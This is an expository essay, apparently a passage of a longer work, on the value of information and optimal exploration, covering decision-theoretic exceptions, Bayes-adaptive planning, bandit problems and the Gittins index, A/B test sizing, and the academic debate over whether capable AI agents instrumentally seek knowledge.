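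An agent that follows causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it would bring about, takes both boxes in either case, so it loses nothing by looking. Defenders of the evidential theory can reply that evidential agents who refuse to look end up with more cubes. Pettigrew reports a 2024 theorem by Michael Nielsen on theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it. Under such a theory, free information never has negative value if and only if the theory is of a causal kind in which supposing an act shifts the probability of each possible world to the worlds that would result from the act.

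### Other ways of handling uncertainty and risk

Some philosophers hold that an agent with little evidence should have a set of probabilities instead of one. In an example from Bradley and Steele, ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, with ten marbles in each. The agent has no idea how many black marbles are in each urn. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will be drawn from. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the marbles are divided, the probability of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

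The agent can learn for free which urn will be used. The probability of black could then be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. If the agent chooses the act with the best worst-case expected value, it will refuse the bet and get 0, so it would pay up to 1 not to know which urn it is. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) also argues that agents with sets of probabilities can do better by ignoring relevant information.

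Bradley and Steele propose a more permissive rule that excludes an act only if some other act has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. They compare the set to a committee whose members each have one precise probability. By the usual theorem, an agent with one precise prior should welcome free information, so the problem doesn't arise for any member alone. The permissive rule keeps each member's favorite act available after every result, so no member can be sure that learning will turn out worse. An agent with the whole set may therefore always accept free information, although the rule sometimes also permits paying to stay ignorant.

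Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory leads to a different exception. It allows a rational agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. To value a gamble, the agent starts with the worst payoff and adds each step up to a better one, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In Ye's example, the function squares the probability, and the agent must choose between two lotteries:

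| | Probability 1/6 | Probability 1/3 | Probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Lottery 1 is worth 0 + 1 × (1/2)² + 1 × (1/6)², or about 0.28, and lottery 2 is worth −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)², or about 0.14, so the agent prefers lottery 1. A free test would show whether the state in the last column holds. If it doesn't, the agent will prefer lottery 2, which is then worth about 1.22, against 1.11 for lottery 1. If it does, both pay 0. Taking the test would therefore leave the agent with the payoffs of lottery 2, which it now values at half as much as those of lottery 1, so it refuses the test.

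Ordinary risk aversion doesn't have this effect. An agent for which each extra cube is worth less than the last can still maximize expected utility, so the theorem covers it.

Critics object that a bookie could charge the agent for withholding the test result. One reply Ahmed and Salow list is that no real bookie knows an agent's preferences that well. They also argue that inconclusive evidence can move an agent away from the truth, so an agent that cares about risk in this way has no independent reason to think free evidence is always welcome. Buchak suggests that refusing the evidence is odd because it is an irrational way to form beliefs, even if it is a rational way to choose acts. Ahmed and Salow report that Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow reject this explanation for anyone who accepts that such risk avoidance is rational.

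### Repairing the theorem

In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extends the theorem to evidence that leaves the agent unsure what it observed. For example, fog on the scanner's display might leave the cube machine only 70% sure that the 80% test of site B was positive. Under Richard Jeffrey's rule, it should take a weighted average of the two posteriors, 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.14, which gives a probability of about 0.55 that B is rich. Graves proves that free information of this kind never has negative expected utility either. Ahmed and Salow object that one can also describe a glance at the unmarked clock as such a shift in probabilities, so Graves's result must exclude some shifts that look like genuine learning.

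Ye instead considers agents that stick to their plans. If an agent is certain to follow the plan that looks best before it gets the evidence, a test that is more informative in Blackwell's sense is never worse than a less informative one, because every plan available with the weaker test is also available with the stronger one. In the lottery example, the agent can still plan to take lottery 1 whatever the test shows, so the test does no harm. At the clock, the agent can plan to ignore the glance. If only a fifth of its judgments about what the glance has left open are wrong, it could do even better by planning to bet against its impression, which would be worth 2 on average.

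The principle doesn't show that a rational agent should stick to its plans. The lottery agent would have to choose lottery 1 while preferring lottery 2, and decision theorists disagree about whether that is rational. In the sale of the patch, a private plan doesn't help, because the machine would need to convince the neighbor in advance that it will sell regardless of what the scan shows.

Ahmed and Salow's own fix does not require the agent to learn anything. They advise an agent to make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. For example, the cube machine could connect a perfect sensor directly to its steering so that it drives to B only if B is rich. It would benefit from the sensor without changing its beliefs.

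Pettigrew's treatment is the most general. He values an opportunity to learn by the payoffs of the acts the agent would actually choose afterwards, weighted by the agent's current probabilities. This method works even when the evidence is misleading or the agent updates badly, and it allows false evidence to have value. In one example, an assistant will truthfully identify a guilty finance or operations chief but will lie to protect the chief executive. Asking the assistant is still worthwhile if nobody could prosecute the chief executive anyway.

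With this measure, Kevin Dorst and colleagues found the exact condition under which learning never has negative value in any decision, which they call Total Trust. It requires that, for any quantity and any threshold, if the agent supposes that its later self will expect the quantity to be at least that high, its present self expects the same on that supposition. The clock violates this condition because whenever the later self expects a bet on even to pay off, the present self can infer that the hand is at an odd position.

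### Which exceptions affect ordinary learners

An ordinary reward-maximizing learner has one prior, ranks its policies by expected reward and discounts by a constant factor. If it also keeps a record of its observations and can tell them apart, it doesn't face the problems of the clock, the urns or the lotteries. The urn and lottery problems arise only under a non-standard decision theory, and the clock problem arises only under a disputed account of evidence. Newcomb's problem affects a learner only if it treats its own acts as evidence of things they don't cause. Preferences can change without any special theory, but with a constant discount factor they change only if something alters the learner's goals.

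Hidden costs, other players and doubts about updating can affect any learner, including one that maximizes expected utility. Such doubts are likely to be common, since any learner too limited to apply Bayes' rule exactly has reason to doubt that it will use new evidence well. These three exceptions make it harder to infer a learner's goals from the information it declines. For example, the cube machine may turn down a free scan of a patch it could sell because of the neighbor, while still caring about cubes as much as ever.

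## Planning exploration over many steps

The cube machine tested site B once and then made a single choice. In a longer task, an agent acts, learns and acts again, so one result can affect hundreds of later choices, including choices about what to investigate next. To plan for this, an agent can treat its beliefs as part of its situation.

### Putting beliefs into the state

A Bayes-adaptive MDP is a Markov decision process whose states pair the physical state with a belief, meaning a probability for each environment the agent might be in. A machine at the mine that thinks the odd patch is probably rich is therefore in a different state from one that thinks it is barren. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) credits the idea to work that began with Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it does know how this larger process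 behaves, because it can find the probability of each observation by averaging over the environments and then update its belief with Bayes' rule.

Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the Bellman equation for the best achievable value V of a state s and belief b. In slightly different notation, it is:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ r(s, a, b) + γ × sum over s′ of P(s′ given s, a, b) × V(s′, b′) ]

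Here r(s, a, b) is the reward the agent expects from action a given its current beliefs, P is the probability of the next state s′ averaged over the possible environments, and b′ is the agent's posterior after seeing s′. If the agent is also unsure about rewards, the sum also runs over the rewards it might see.

The equation contains no bonus for exploring. Learning has value only through b′, because a better-informed agent can choose better from s′ onward. By the theorem on free information, acting on b′ is on average at least as good as ignoring the latest observation. Replacing b′ with b would make the agent plan as if it would never learn anything, which *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) treats as a different decision problem.

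Lidayan and colleagues split V(s, b) into the value the state would have for an agent that still had its original beliefs and the extra value that comes from what the agent has learned since. Searching an empty section of a maze adds to the second part because it leaves the agent less to search, while watching television may teach the agent a lot without adding anything. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) gives the example of a racing game, in which a Bayes-optimal driver on an unfamiliar track first tests the brakes to learn how slippery the surface is, giving up some early reward.

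### A bandit solved backward

Suppose an agent has two arms and a fixed number of pulls, and values rewards from all pulls equally. It knows that the first arm pays 0.6 on every pull. The second arm pays 1 with some fixed probability and nothing otherwise. The agent has never tried this arm and has a uniform prior over that probability. After k wins in n pulls of the second arm, the probability that its next pull wins is (k + 1) / (n + 2). That is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one win and 1/3 after one loss.

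Backward induction solves the problem from the last pull to the first. With one pull left, the agent should take the known arm, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. With two left, trying the new arm first gives an expected 0.5 from that pull. After a win the agent would stay for an expected 2/3, and after a loss it would go back to the known arm for 0.6. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.3 = 1.133, which is less than the 1.2 from taking the known arm twice.

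| Pulls left | Known arm every time | New arm first, then the best choice | Reward given up on the first pull | Value of what the first pull reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 | 0.1 | 0.133 |

With four pulls, trying the new arm becomes worthwhile. After a win, the three remaining pulls are worth 2.067, because the agent can stay with an arm that now looks better than 0.6. After a loss they are worth 1.8, the same as before. The average gain from knowing the result is therefore half of 0.267, or 0.133. The first pull gives up the same 0.1 in expected reward in every row, but its result is worth more when the agent has more pulls left to use it on.

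### Why the best plan includes giving up

If the first try fails, the agent goes back to the known arm for good, even though the chance that the new arm is better is still 0.16, down from 0.4 at the start. If the first try succeeds and the second fails, the agent also goes back for good, although that chance is then 0.35. It never returns to the new arm because each pull of the known arm leaves its beliefs unchanged and leaves fewer pulls on which new information could help.

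The optimal plan includes giving up after the first loss. An agent that kept trying would sometimes avoid abandoning a good arm, but on average it would lose more than it gained.

The same thing can happen when there is no last pull. In "A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing" (1974), Michael Rothschild studied a seller who chooses among a finite set of prices without knowing how customers will respond. Even a seller who acts optimally may never fully learn the demand and may settle permanently on a worse price. Other economists extended this result in 1988 and 1991 to sellers with a wider range of choices. In 1992, Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram showed that whenever an optimal discounting strategy picks an arm, there is a positive probability that it will pick that arm forever, even if there are infinitely many arms.

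Lidayan and colleagues make the same point with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, but 10% of the time a nearby bush is better. The caterpillar can eat where it is for a sure reward or give up some reward to check the bush. If it discounts the future heavily, its best policy is never to check. An agent that settles for a worse option therefore isn't necessarily irrational or indifferent to the outcome. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) point out in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* that to be sure of finding the best arm in every case, an agent would have to keep sampling all of them forever. Being sure of finding the best arm is a different objective from earning the most reward on average under a prior.

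### The Gittins index

The computation needed to solve a bandit backward grows quickly as arms are added. With three arms and a cutoff of 100 pulls, it takes about 1.1 billion evaluations, by the formula in Villar and colleagues' review. In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones showed that a method requiring far less computation gives the optimal answer. The agent assigns each arm a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on what the agent knows about that arm, and always pulls the arm with the highest number. Computing an index with the same cutoff takes about 4,900 evaluations, however many arms there are.

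The index answers a hypothetical question. Suppose the agent could have a sure payment on every pull instead of playing this arm. How large would the payment have to be before the agent saw no point in trying the arm at all? In symbols:

G = max over stopping rules of E[ sum of γⁱ × rᵢ ] / E[ sum of γⁱ ]

Both sums run from the first pull until the agent stops. A stopping rule may depend on the results so far, such as "stop after the first loss". This freedom raises the index of an uncertain arm above its average payoff, because the agent can drop the arm if it does badly and keep it if it does well.

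Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, use a search problem to show why an agent needs such an index. An agent has already found a prize worth 10 and may open up to two boxes, at a cost of 1 each, before keeping one prize. Box 1 holds 14 with probability 1/2, and box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5. Otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one box, it should choose box 1, which gives an expected 11 after costs, against 10.6 for box 2. But because it can open the other box if the first is empty, starting with box 2 is better, at 11.4 against 11.3. An agent that looks only one step ahead would wrongly start with box 1. A box's index is the value of a prize in hand at which the box stops being worth opening. The index is 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so an agent that opens the box with the higher index correctly starts with box 2.

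The index for the new arm in the 0.6 bandit rises with the discount factor γ. The values below for γ = 0.5 to 0.9 come from the tables in Katehakis and Derman's *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (1985), multiplied by 1 − γ to turn totals into payments per pull. Those for 0.99 come from Villar and colleagues.

| Discount factor γ | Untried | After one loss | After two losses |
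|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.376 | 0.280 |
| 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.426 | 0.318 |
| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.500 | 0.380 |
| 0.99 | 0.870 | 0.701 | 0.567 |

When the alternative is a sure reward of 0.6, an agent with γ = 0.5 never tries the new arm. With γ = 0.75 or 0.9, it tries the arm and drops it for good if the first pull loses. With γ = 0.99, it continues after one initial loss but stops if the first two pulls both lose, when there is still a 6.4% chance that the arm is better. All four agents have the same prior and the same goal, so their exploration differs only because they value later rewards differently.

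Uncertainty also raises the index. At γ = 0.9, an arm with nine wins and nine losses has the same average as an untried one, but its index is only 0.537. For rewards that follow a bell curve, *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that the index never falls as the prior becomes more spread out. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that, in the same kind of problem, as γ approaches 1, the index approaches the value that the arm's true average has only a 1 − γ chance of exceeding. At γ = 0.99, the index would be at about the 99th percentile of the agent's beliefs about that average. The agent's estimates are unbiased, and it behaves optimistically only because it can act on good news many times.

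The theorem holds only if the agent plays one arm at a time, the arms it isn't playing stay unchanged, discounting is by a constant factor, and the horizon is infinite. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a case with a fixed number of pulls in which the index rule switches to a second arm too readily, although in tests with two arms and short runs the rule behaved almost exactly like the optimal strategy. The theorem also doesn't cover the cube machine that has to drive to the patch, because its location limits what it can dig next.

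### What a policy gains by remembering

In a fully known environment, the best action depends only on the current state, so an agent can follow a fixed rule from states to actions without remembering what it has tried. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a rule can fail badly when the environment is uncertain.

In one example, an agent searches a tree in which every junction splits in two, T levels deep. A prize of 1 is equally likely to be at any of the 2ᵀ endpoints, and if the agent reaches an empty one, it can jump back to the top. A policy that learns as it goes rules out each empty endpoint and tries another, so it always finds the prize and earns 1. The best memoryless policy earns 1/2ᵀ on average, which is less than 0.001 for ten levels.

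The size of this gap depends on the setup. The proof assumes the memoryless policy gets one trip down the tree, which is right for a policy that always turns the same way at each junction. A memoryless policy that turned at random and could keep jumping back would also find the prize eventually. With as many trips as there are endpoints, it would succeed about 63% of the time in a large tree. The example also has no discounting. If each move, including the jump back, reduced the value of later rewards by 1%, the learning policy's advantage over the fixed one in a ten-level tree would fall from about a thousandfold to about tenfold. The theorem shows that learning during the task can greatly increase reward, but the exponential gap applies to tasks where the agent has plenty of time and the alternative is a single fixed guess.

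### Why exact planning is out of reach

Outside special cases such as the Gittins bandit, nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for a problem of realistic size, so practical learners have to approximate it. An agent in a world with ten states and four actions may face 40 combinations of action and next state at each step, which makes about 10¹⁶ possible histories after ten steps. Different histories can lead to different beliefs, and the agent needs a plan for each. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agent has to average over all possible environments at every new observation, so the averages are nested.

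**Posterior sampling**, also known as Thompson sampling, replaces planning over beliefs with acting on a guess about the environment. As *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes, the agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, works out the best policy for that environment, follows it for an episode, updates its beliefs and draws again. The agent explores because its guesses vary, and it explores less as they come to agree.

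In the 0.6 bandit, posterior sampling would try the new arm 40% of the time at first and 16% of the time after a loss. It ignores how many pulls are left, so it may try the arm on the last pull, when the result can't help. Over four pulls it earns about 2.33 on average, less than the 2.4 from never exploring. Over a long run it does much better, because its chance of trying the new arm never falls to zero. Its average reward per pull approaches 0.68, which is what an agent that knew both arms would get.

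**Planning with the average model.** An agent can also average its possible environments into one and plan as if that average were the true environment. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) describes this as fixing the belief during planning. This takes little computation, but it leaves the value of learning out of the plan. In the bandit, the new arm's expected reward under the average model is 0.5, so the agent never tries it, even with a million pulls left.

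Ma and Lee fix this by changing the reward. For each action, the agent mixes its estimate of the reward with a measure of its uncertainty, which gets more weight when the agent is more uncertain. The estimate for a new action therefore gets little weight, since it is probably wrong. If uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of tries, its weight after 100 tries is a tenth of what it was after one. For a broad class of priors, the method needs nearly as few steps to learn as any method could, and in tests with rare rewards and long tasks it learned from less experience than competing methods.

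A simpler repair is to add a bonus to the estimated reward. The bonus is often β / √N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and β sets the bonus's size, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Suppose β is 0.4 and the new arm keeps winning half the time. The agent will prefer the new arm to the 0.6 arm until it has tried the new arm 16 times, because 0.5 + 0.4 / √16 = 0.6. The bonus stands in for the value a full planner would assign to b′, and a designer who expects a longer task can choose a larger β.

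An exploration bonus that never fades can pull the final policy away from the task, so it is no longer just a means to reward. In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove that bonuses based on information gain, the expected change from prior to posterior, shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment. A bonus for prediction error has no such guarantee, because some events stay unpredictable however well the agent understands them. Their planner, which uses the information-gain bonus, clearly outperformed the other methods they tried in environments with sparse rewards.

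**Approximating the full plan.** Other methods keep b′ in the calculation and save computation by examining only some possible futures. Hau and Abate build on a 2012 algorithm that searches a tree of states and beliefs. In each simulation, the agent follows a promising branch, uses a sampled environment to generate what happens next, updates the simulated belief and passes the resulting reward back up the tree. After many simulations, the branch with the best average approximates the Bayes-optimal action. Their version handles tasks specified in logic, such as reaching a goal without entering a forbidden area. It met those specifications more often, and with less experience, than methods that learn without a model of the environment.

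Another way to save effort is to do most of the work in advance by training a neural network on many sampled environments. The network learns to compress its history into something like a belief and to act well on it, and the training environments serve as the prior. De Vries and colleagues combined such a network with a planner that simulates many futures at once, and trained it on a single graphics processor. On a small grid world and a function-optimization task, giving the planner more computation made training more efficient in both experience and running time.

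Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to language models that solve math problems. During training, their method treats several candidate answers as rival hypotheses and lowers the weight of those that don't fit the rewards seen so far. In a toy version, a small model had to find the right three-symbol sequence for a prompt it hadn't seen in training. A standard learner memorized the training sequences and failed, while theirs learned to try sequences it hadn't yet ruled out. On real math problems, the gains were much smaller than the tree theorem might suggest. Averaged over four benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 60.3% accuracy, against 58.4% with a standard method, and used up to 50% fewer tokens (the units of text a model writes).

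## Estimating how much knowledge a goal calls for

Nobody can compute an exact exploration plan for most realistic problems, but an agent can roughly estimate how much investigation a goal justifies from three quantities: the gain each time the knowledge leads to a better choice, the number of times the agent will use it, and the chance that it changes what the agent does.

Suppose the cube machine must build a fixed plant at site A or site B and can never move it. As before, A yields 50 cubes a season for certain, while B yields 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise none. A deep survey that settles whether B is rich is worth the same 0.4 × 50 = 20 cubes as the perfect test was, but now for every season the plant runs. In general:

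value of the knowledge ≈ chance of a different choice × gain per use × number of uses

For an agent that discounts, the number of uses is 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 seasons at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.95. If the survey takes 300 cubes, the machine should skip it at γ = 0.9, where it is worth 200, and do it at γ = 0.95, where it is worth 400. The machine with γ = 0.9 should also do the survey if the plant is twice as large, because the survey is then worth 400. A larger or longer-lasting goal can therefore justify more study.

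The estimate assumes that the agent has no better way to learn the same thing. If the machine could move, it could dig at B for a season. It would average 40 cubes that season, instead of the 70 it would average if it knew in advance, and would do just as well afterward. The survey would then be worth at most 30 cubes, however long the horizon.

Of the three quantities, the chance that the information will change the agent's choice is usually the hardest to estimate, especially when the agent has no idea what it might find. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the agent can rely on how similar cases turned out. For example, it might always investigate a strange squawk in the bathroom, but investigate a discolored patch of ground only when doing so takes few resources. If one odd patch in 200 turned out to hold ore worth 5,000 cubes, a survey would be worth 25 cubes on average, and the machine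 could adjust that figure as it surveyed more patches.

### Testing on part of a population

The survey had a fixed price, but an agent often learns by trying its options on the same units it wants to do well by, so a longer trial may give more of them a worse option. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) works out the best size for such a test. In one of its examples, a company has two versions of a web page and expects N visitors. It shows each version to n visitors, then shows the one that got more clicks to the remaining N − 2n. A larger test makes the choice more reliable but leaves fewer visitors to benefit from it.

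The company's prior for each page's average payoff is the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Individual responses vary around a page's average with standard deviation s. Since neither page looks better at the start, the test visitors yield what they would have yielded if the company had picked a page at random. The expected gain over picking at random comes entirely from the remaining visitors:

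gain = (N − 2n) × (σ / √π) × √(n / (n + r)), where r = (s / σ)²

The middle factor is the average advantage of the better page over a random one, and the last is the fraction of that advantage the test captures. The gain is largest when 4n² + 6rn = rN, which gives Feit and Berman's formula for the best test size:

n* = √(rN/4 + (3r/4)²) − 3r/4

For large N this is close to ½√(rN), so the test size grows as the square root of the population. Feit and Berman used 2,101 past website tests to estimate an average click rate of 68%, with σ = 0.03 and s about 0.466, so r is about 242. They calculated the row for 100,000 visitors, and the other two rows use the same formulas.

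| Visitors | Test visitors per page | Share of visitors in the test | Chance of choosing the worse page | Extra clicks over a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 617 | 12.3% | 18% | 126 |
| 100,000 | 2,284 | 4.6% | 10% | 1,536 |
| 1,000,000 | 7,595 | 1.5% | 6% | 16,409 |

Increasing the population from 100,000 visitors to a million makes the test 3.3 times as large and the gain a little more than ten times as large, so a smaller share of visitors goes to exploration. That share is largest for tiny populations, but it never exceeds a third under the formula.

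A 10% chance of choosing the worse page is acceptable because the mistake is likely only when the two pages are nearly equal, and then it loses few clicks. A conventional significance test, planned to detect a 2% improvement, would need 18,468 visitors per page regardless of the population size. With a population of 100,000 visitors, it would produce 476 fewer clicks than the smaller test.

N counts everyone who will visit while the chosen page is in use, so keeping the page for twice as long is equivalent to doubling the traffic. The value of a click doesn't affect the best test size, because the company's losses during the test and its gains afterward are both in clicks. If each click were worth ten times as much, s and σ would both rise tenfold and r would stay the same. A higher value per use justifies more study only if part of the cost is fixed, like the price of the survey.

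The formula also assumes that neither option is the favorite at the start. When one is, testing may not be worthwhile for a small population, just as the agent with a sure reward of 0.6 from one arm had no reason to try the new arm with fewer than four pulls left. The company switches only once. If it used posterior sampling and adjusted after every visitor, it would get 136 more clicks from 100,000 visitors, but Feit and Berman think the gain may not be worth the extra complexity.

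### When investigation stops paying

The first observations are worth far more than later ones. With 100,000 visitors, a test of only 100 per page gains about 914 of the possible 1,536 clicks. Halving or doubling the best test size loses a little over 2% of the gain, so an agent that gets the three quantities only roughly right can explore about as well as one that calculates them exactly.

Diminishing returns can permanently end exploration. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence with a billion galaxies whose only goal is to eat tasty cheesecake, and which can't work out the best recipe without tasting it. It might use its first million years and one entire galaxy to try every plausible kind of cheesecake once. When the expected improvement from another trial became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end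 of time.

This mind explores more than any human civilization has, using a billionth of its own resources. The web page formula would give a share that small at a population of about 2.4 × 10²⁰. An observer who arrived after the first million years would see no exploration and might conclude that the mind had never been curious. Stopping for good is the best policy because the tastiness of a cheesecake doesn't change once the mind has learned it, and because the mind's preferences include no penalty for boredom. If its tastes drifted or new ingredients kept turning up, it would have a reason to start exploring again.

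Some goals justify very little investigation. *Instrumental Divergence*, by J. Dmitri Gallow, gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Any time spent improving its mind or technology would delay the milk. The goal is small, the horizon is short, and the agent already knows almost everything relevant to the goal.

A small goal doesn't by itself limit investigation. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check that there are 32, and it would keep checking as long as it had nothing better to do. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an error, and each check finds and fixes 90% of any remaining errors. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If each check also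 carried a 0.05% risk of ruining a paperclip beyond repair, the agent would stop after two. If checking had no such risk and no other downside, the agent would keep checking indefinitely.

### Whether almost every goal calls for knowledge

Two well-known arguments hold that this reasoning applies to nearly any capable agent. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Better reasoning is one of these goals, and Bostrom adds that agents will tend to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. He avoids the word "drive" because an agent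 can pursue such a goal without any urge to, as people do when they file their tax returns.

Bostrom also limits the claim. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and one that must spend resources to acquire or store knowledge may prefer to have less. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it permanently attaches itself to a suitable rock and then digests part of its own brain. He expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in one special case, when its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence and so shape the future as it likes. In the estimate above, both the stakes and the number of uses would then be very large.

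Gallow objects that the thesis conflates what an agent would benefit from having with what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his own ends, but he doesn't try to become one because the money isn't worth the time it would take or the risk of failure. Similarly, at γ = 0.9 the machine would benefit from having the answer to the 300-cube survey but is right not to carry it out. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, already allows for this by counting a strategy as convergent only if no other strategy would serve the goal better. That answers the objection, but it also means that listing the benefits of knowledge isn't enough to establish convergence.

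In his second, more technical objection, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if nobody knew anything about her desires. He models her desires as numbers, one for each complete way the world could go, drawn independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. Given any two plans, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. Some biases appear when there are more than two. If the draws are normal, with equal spread, Sia tends to favor plans that leave less to chance, because a plan with many possible outcomes averages the good ones with the bad and is less often the best. She also tends to favor first steps that leave her more choices later. But Gallow finds no bias towards cognitive enhancement, and thinks it may leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she would choose with a better mind.

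Looking before choosing does better than this in Gallow's own model. Suppose a site is equally likely to be rich or barren, and Sia has two possible acts. Without a survey she has two plans. With a free survey she has four, because she can choose an act for each result. All six plans leave the same amount to chance, and in any pair she is equally likely to prefer either one. Yet if the values of the worlds are drawn from a normal distribution, the best of the six plans begins with a survey about 58% of the time. With ten possible acts and five equally likely states, the figure is about 99%. Both figures include cases where Sia dislikes surveying for its own sake, since the worlds in which she surveys get their own values.

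The result depends on both acts remaining possible after the survey. If the survey took so long that only one of them did, there would be one plan with a survey and two without, and the best plan would include the survey only a third of the time. This supports Gallow's broader point that Sia's behavior depends on the decision she faces, and that proponents of the thesis have to say which decisions they have in mind.

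The assumption of independent draws is also questionable, because the cube machine always assigns the same number to two worlds with equally many cubes. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* therefore considers a different question than Gallow does: whether the best policies for most goals with a short description fall within some simply defined class. If those goals are indifferent to surveying itself, then by the theorem on free information, none of them ever gives a reason against a free survey. But it is unclear which distribution of goals is right, because an AI system gets its goals from training, and neither independent draws nor a list of short descriptions models that process.

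*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic problem. Arguments like Bostrom's rely on the idea that an act "promotes" a goal, so they need an account of what that means. The paper examines accounts based on probability and on fit, and concludes that neither kind supports the dangerous forms of convergence. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the value of information is a workable measure of promotion. The problem is more serious for agents whose goals don't come with a utility function.

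Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently competent paperclip maker would not ignore electromagnetism and so fall behind more curious agents. Anyone who predicts that it would is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the agent does, and such an agent would know that way too. The argument works only for agents that plan well enough to see how a distant subject might become useful.

An agent also has a stronger reason to learn facts than to redesign its own mind, though Omohundro and Bostrom treat the two as closely related. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that self-improvement is less likely than most models assume. An agent that redesigns itself may end up with different goals, and Gallow's model shows a bias towards keeping one's desires in many simple decisions. A survey of site B carries no comparable risk, because the machine will still want cubes whatever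 it finds.

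## Finding the least exploration a reliable learner must do

The estimates so far depend on a prior or on a record of similar cases. A designer who trusts neither can instead require a learner to do well in every environment it might plausibly face. That requirement alone forces the learner to explore a certain amount.

The usual measure is regret, the reward a learner loses over a run compared with always acting as well as possible. In a bandit, each worse arm adds regret equal to the number of times the learner pulls it, multiplied by the gap between its average payoff and the best arm's. If the best arm pays 0.6 on average and another pays 0.5, each pull of the second adds 0.1.

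A learner that always pulls the first arm has no regret in this problem, but its regret would grow by 0.1 with every pull if the payoffs were swapped. To exclude such learners, theorists consider only those that do well across a class of environments. Chan (2022) calls a learner uniformly good if, in every environment of the class, its regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, the number of pulls. Regret that grows like ln T meets this condition, but regret that grows like √T does not. Other authors call the same learners consistent or uniformly fast convergent.

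### The Lai-Robbins bound

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that a uniformly good learner has to keep trying every worse arm. For large T:

expected pulls of a worse arm ≥ ln T / KL(worse arm, best arm)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here it measures how much evidence one pull of the worse arm gives, on average, that the arm doesn't pay as much as the best one. For arms that pay 1 with probability p or q and otherwise nothing, it is:

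KL(p, q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) gives a short proof that compares the true environment with a similar one where the neglected arm is best. The proof goes as follows for the arms paying 0.6 and 0.5.

1. Imagine an altered problem in which the first arm still pays 0.6 but the second pays 0.61.
2. Only pulls of the second arm can distinguish the two problems, because the first arm behaves identically in both. Each such pull gives KL(0.5, 0.61) ≈ 0.0248 units of evidence on average, so N pulls give 0.0248 × N.
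3. A uniformly good learner has to behave very differently in the two problems. In the true one, the second arm's share of the pulls shrinks to zero. In the altered one, the first arm gets fewer than T^α pulls once T is large enough, for any α above zero.
4. The learner's behavior can't differ by more than its evidence does. The KL divergence between the second arm's shares of the pulls in the two problems is therefore at most 0.0248 × N.
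5. With one share near 0 and the other within T^α / T of 1, that divergence is about ln(T / T^α) = (1 − α) × ln T. Since α can be as small as one likes, N must be at least about ln T / 0.0248, or 40 ln T.
6. The altered payoff could be any number above 0.6. As it approaches 0.6, the evidence per pull falls to KL(0.5, 0.6) ≈ 0.0204, and the minimum rises to 49 ln T.

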